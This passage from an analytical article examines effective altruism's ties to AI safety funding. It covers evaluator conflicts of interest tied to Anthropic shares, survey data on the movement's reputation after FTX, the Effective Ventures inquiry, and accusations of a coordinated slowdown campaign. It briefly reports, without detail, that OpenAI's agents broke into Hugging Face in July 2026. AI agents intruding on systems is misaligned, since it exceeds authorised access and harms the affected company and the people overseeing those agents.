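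The suggestion that Moskovitz profits is the weakest part of the accusation. He and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict. In reply to the accusation, he said the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought no personal benefit. Berger wrote that they had not gone to Coefficient Giving. Forbes had described the recipient only as a nonprofit, without naming it.

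Moskovitz hasn't named the nonprofit that holds the stake, and public filings don't identify it. Good Ventures' latest available tax return shows $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of listed companies, but it groups private investments under general headings and doesn't name Anthropic. Now that Anthropic trades publicly, a future return may show the shares if the foundation has them.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free computing on their models for tests. It also says no company has paid it for an assessment that names the company. It announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos does not report how much of this came from Coefficient Giving, an amount that matters a great deal to Bass's argument.

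Moving the shares to a nonprofit solved the problem of personal gain, but the nonprofit itself could still gain from a rise in Anthropic's value. If it still holds 0.8 percent of Anthropic and the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its stake is worth $12 billion, and a report that raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent would add $120 million to that. People who believe their grants save lives have a reason to want a larger budget, and that motive is harder to guard against than greed. Nobody has shown that this incentive affected any review.

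The conflict of interest could also make evaluators too harsh. Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, examined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. A damaging report on OpenAI could help Anthropic and raise the value of Moskovitz's former shares. There is no evidence that Redwood was unfair, but OpenAI's defenders could cite the conflict whenever they dislike a finding.

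Anthropic's new wealth will make financial conflicts of interest more common. Under its safety policy of February 2026, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, noted on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially close to the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to the groups that might review it. A reviewer funded by these donations could meet the policy's standard because it owned no Anthropic shares, but its budget would still depend on their value. Employees could reduce the problem by selling their shares before donating, or by giving through a fund that chooses recipients without telling them, but the social ties between donors and reviewers would remain.

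### Groups that want AI development to stop

Some of the people in the movement who are most worried about AI fear that they will get little of the new money. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that MIRI, PauseAI and a similar group called Evitable would receive little from the sale of Anthropic stock. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer disclosed in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

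Anthropic employees may have reasons other than self-interest for not funding PauseAI. Someone who believes that AI development should stop is unlikely to work at Anthropic, so most employees would decline to fund a campaign for a halt even if they owned no shares. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and a donor who sincerely agrees with him will give to evaluators and technical research instead of PauseAI. Anthropic's own fund can't pay for lobbying, which excludes much of what such groups do but also keeps the fund from lobbying for Anthropic.

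The evidence is mixed on whether funders with money in AI companies will support groups that want AI development halted. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, but those grants began long before MIRI called for a halt. Tallinn's case is better evidence that they will. He led Anthropic's first funding round, and his judges still recommended a grant to MIRI in 2025, though it was less than 5 percent of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute that year.

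## Damage to reputation and the political dispute over effective altruism

In early 2025, about 20 percent of American adults said they had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, but at most 2 percent showed that they knew what effective altruism was. The collapse of FTX could do little damage to the movement's reputation among people who had never heard of it. It did more harm among members, many of whom lost trust in the movement's leaders and became less willing to use its name.

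### What the public knows and thinks

Polls exaggerate how well known a small movement is. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 22 percent said they were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* called that result exceptionally unlikely to be true. About 8 percent of Americans also claim to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities invented to detect false claims of familiarity. Its surveys therefore ask people to explain effective altruism in their own words and count only those whose answers refer to the movement's ideas.

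| Survey of US adults | Sample | Said they had heard of it | Showed that they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (before FTX fell) | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | not stated | 16% | 1% to 3% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 2% or less |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1% to 2% |

The scandal made the movement no better known. Opinion among the few who know it is harder to track, because 1 percent of 5,600 people is only 56. According to *Pulse 2024*, 51 percent of those with a clear understanding of effective altruism felt positive about it in 2024 and 38 percent negative. In early 2025, about seven months later, 65 to 70 percent were positive and 20 to 28 percent negative, but *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) found no reliable change between the two surveys.

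People who knew about both FTX and effective altruism gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who knew only about effective altruism. This doesn't prove that the scandal changed their minds, because some may have heard of effective altruism only through news about Bankman-Fried.

The same researchers read a short description of the movement, including its concern about AI, to people who didn't know it. Fifty-seven percent responded positively, 36 percent were neutral and 7 percent responded negatively. Among Democrats, 67 percent were positive, compared with 50 percent of Republicans. Republican support had also fallen more since 2024 than that of most groups. The gap between the parties predated the Trump administration's sharpest attacks on the movement.

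None of these surveys covers the people whose opinion matters most to AI safety, such as officials, machine learning researchers and potential large donors. Readers pointed out this gap in comments on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), which also reported a claim that people working in policy had become more alarmed than others.

### What members thought

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 people in the movement, and Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* gives their answers:

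- 58 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, and 48 percent about those organisations' leaders.
- 31 percent had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership.
- 38 percent were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly.
- 25 percent had new concerns about its principles, while 66 percent did not.

Most respondents therefore blamed the institutions but still accepted the philosophy. Those who gave priority to AI and other long-term causes were less concerned about the FTX scandal than those who favoured causes such as global poverty, and they trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more. So the scandal weakened loyalty least among the people most likely to fund AI safety or work on it, even though FTX had given their causes the most support.

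Members' satisfaction with the community fell and then partly recovered.

| When members answered | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, after the collapse | 6.95 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

*EA Survey 2022* gives the 2022 figure, and *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) gives the next. The average fell by only half a point, but such averages rarely fall far because people who rate a community at three out of ten usually leave it and stop answering its surveys. Individual answers show the effect better. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction for the periods before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score for the later period and 4 percent a higher one. However, they rated the earlier period from memory, which the scandal may have affected.

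People's behavior changed more than their stated opinions. In the first nine months of 2023, new pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70 percent below the previous year's rate. The movement's newsletter, which had been gaining roughly 290 subscribers a month, began losing about 150 a month. Some of this decline was probably due to reduced spending on outreach, because FTX's funding was also gone.

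### The inquiry and the break-up of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects. Eight days after FTX's bankruptcy, its British charity reported the matter to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Two of the charity's trustees had worked with FTX's foundation, Nick Beckstead as its chief executive and William MacAskill as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December 2022.

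The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) cleared the trustees of failing to protect the charity's money. They had set the FTX funds aside and obtained a legal defence from the National Crime Agency in case the money proved to be criminal property. But the Commission found weaknesses in the charity's governance. New trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and the charity had not trained trustees or staff to recognise conflicts or followed its own financial policies as its income grew. The Commission found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests, but it was sometimes unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation.

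The Commission imposed no penalty and gave the charity formal advice. Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing" and quoted its conclusion that the trustees had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". "These things" were the weaknesses the Commission had mentioned earlier in the same sentence.

Zachary Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, gave a franker account in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). Neither the British nor the American charity had a chief executive when FTX fell, he wrote, so their boards made executive decisions for a dozen projects. The charities had one in-house lawyer, who had started that July. They then hired chief executives and a legal team, began checking the background of large donors, and made board members report conflicts of interest. Every member of both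 boards has since left, and new members must have more operational experience.

The boards also decided to make every project independent and wind down Effective Ventures. If one project took a bad risk or ran out of money, the others could suffer, and the boards had too little time to supervise each one. 80,000 Hours left in 2025 and set up two British bodies, each with its own board. Separation limits the damage one scandal can do, but the successors still depend on many of the same donors.

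Robinson refused one reform that many members wanted, a public investigation of how the movement's leaders had dealt with Bankman-Fried. The law firm Mintz had already conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and Effective Ventures had paid over $750,000 for this and related work. Effective Ventures published only the overall result, that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charities knew of the fraud. Robinson argued that people with new information would talk only in confidence, and that a report without names or details would not restore trust.

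His argument is strong against an inquiry meant to assign blame, but weaker against a study of why the warnings about Bankman-Fried from 2018 onwards led to so little change. Journalists had already published many of those warnings, and such a study would not need to identify who was at fault. In the follow-up survey a year after the collapse, 46 percent of members wanted more change than they had seen, and 26 percent disagreed.

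### The other blows of 2023

In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email from the mid-1990s in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email. Critics complained that he had disowned the slur more clearly than the claim. Oxford University investigated and, according to the outcome Bostrom later published, accepted that his apology was sincere and did not consider him a racist.

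The next month TIME reported that seven women connected to the movement had described sexual harassment, coercion or assault. Members of the community often live with, date and work for one another, so a woman who complained could lose her home or her job. Effective Ventures then investigated an earlier incident involving one of its trustees, who resigned. It found no wider pattern inside the charity and made it easier to complain anonymously. This helps the charity's own staff, but much of what TIME described took place in a social scene that no employer controls.

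That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Many people attributed the dismissal to effective altruists trying to stop a company they considered dangerous. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

Two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. Because the board had six members, they also needed the votes of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The evidence therefore points to a dispute about honesty,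 although by then few people were interested in the distinction. Directors who feared AI may still have been less willing to tolerate a chief executive they could not trust.

### Elitism and convenient fears

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, object to effective altruism's ideas. They group it with longtermism, transhumanism, rationalism and three smaller futurist movements under the acronym TESCREAL. In their account, these movements share people and donors and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human race by controlling who had children. They argue that a small, privileged group uses the promise of a perfected future to justify building artificial general intelligence, while others suffer the resulting labour exploitation, biased systems and pollution. They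 want engineers to build limited systems for defined purposes instead.

The history supports part of this criticism. Many early donors to MIRI were transhumanists, and the institute first set out to hasten smarter-than-human machines. But transhumanists generally want people to choose their own enhancements, which is the opposite of compulsory eugenics. Members of the group also have incompatible aims, since MIRI now wants to halt the technology that others are racing to build. Most of the movement's money has gone to causes such as malaria prevention, which don't depend on a theory of a perfected future. Even if an idea has ugly origins, they don't show whether AI is dangerous. The criticism is more persuasive about power, because a few donors and their advisers have decided which futures deserve study.

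Other critics say that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful, inviting licensing rules that small rivals can't afford, and drawing attention away from harms that AI already does. These effects are possible, and company leaders have signed public warnings about extinction. But many of the most prominent warnings come from people who gain nothing from AI sales, and MIRI's proposals would shut down the companies' main business.

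The claim about attention is the easiest to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read about AI's existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. That result concerns ordinary readers and doesn't show whether foundations or legislators have limited time and money to divide between the two.

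### The accusation of a funded network

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture" strategy of scaring state governments into rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Many in the administration came to see effective altruism as a source of exaggerated fears, according to the AFP explainer in The Standard.

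Critics could connect a series of events in the summer of 2026 to support the accusation. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Within weeks a congressman proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", and about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow automated AI development. METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

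The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, alleged that effective altruists had planned this sequence to win public support for a slowdown. Its evidence consists mostly of jobs, friendships and donations, and many of these links are on record:

- Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, which helped to organise the letter, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy.
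- Encode AI, the letter's other organiser, received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.
- METR's founder started a student effective altruism group in 2015, and Redwood's large donors include Coefficient Giving.
- Anthropic ranked second among contributors to the campaign of Ted Lieu, the congressman who proposed the kill switch bill. American companies can't give to federal candidates directly, so such rankings usually combine gifts from employees and a company's political committee.

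The newspaper inferred the plan from these links. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn fund so much of AI safety that almost any group in the field would have a link to one of them, even if it had not coordinated with anyone. Some links are weaker than they look. The FTX money the newspaper mentions reached Longview about two years before Hedley worked there. The article describes Tallinn as the founder and leader of the Future of Life Institute, but he is a co-founder and its president is Max Tegmark.

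The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his announcement from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Three accounts reposted the announcement within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's general counsel and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Somebody had clearly prepared the publicity, and at least some campaigners probably knew about it in advance. That is normal for a resignation meant to attract attention, and it doesn't connect Coxon to the July letter or to Amodei's essay.

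The theory also does not easily explain who agreed with Amodei. Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed the essay within hours, even though directors linked to the movement had fired Altman. The newspaper does not claim that effective altruists caused the attack on Hugging Face, which gave AI researchers and politicians an obvious reason to act at the same time.

The article quotes no reply from anyone it names. That September, METR had separately answered a similar accusation by saying that it takes no money from AI companies. Critics have shown that the people involved share funders, friends and beliefs and campaign together, but not that anyone directed the sequence.

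### Declining the label

Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, although Holden Karnofsky is his former housemate and now his brother-in-law. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Critics treat such statements as evasive. The statements may be partly tactical, since people now associate the name with FTX and with hostility from Washington, and a company that sells to governments has good reason to avoid both. But the movement has no membership list, and a person can fear AI or give away a fortune without accepting its method of comparing causes. The label is therefore a poor guide to influence, and the Amodeis have documented ties to Karnofsky whatever they call themselves.

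Donations are also a poor measure of the movement's reputation, because people can give to the causes that effective altruists recommend while avoiding the name. According to Cari Tuna, most of the outside donors whom Coefficient Giving advises don't belong to the movement. Her and Moskovitz's giving grew mainly because they chose to spend faster, and the fortunes at Anthropic come from its share price.

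Participation is a better test, and it has improved. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that engagement with its programmes grew in 2025 at least twice as fast as its target of 7.5 to 10 percent. However, the number of people answering surveys of members fell from 3,567 in 2022 to roughly 1,850 in 2024. The fall could reflect how widely Rethink Priorities advertised each survey as well as how many people still wanted to answer.
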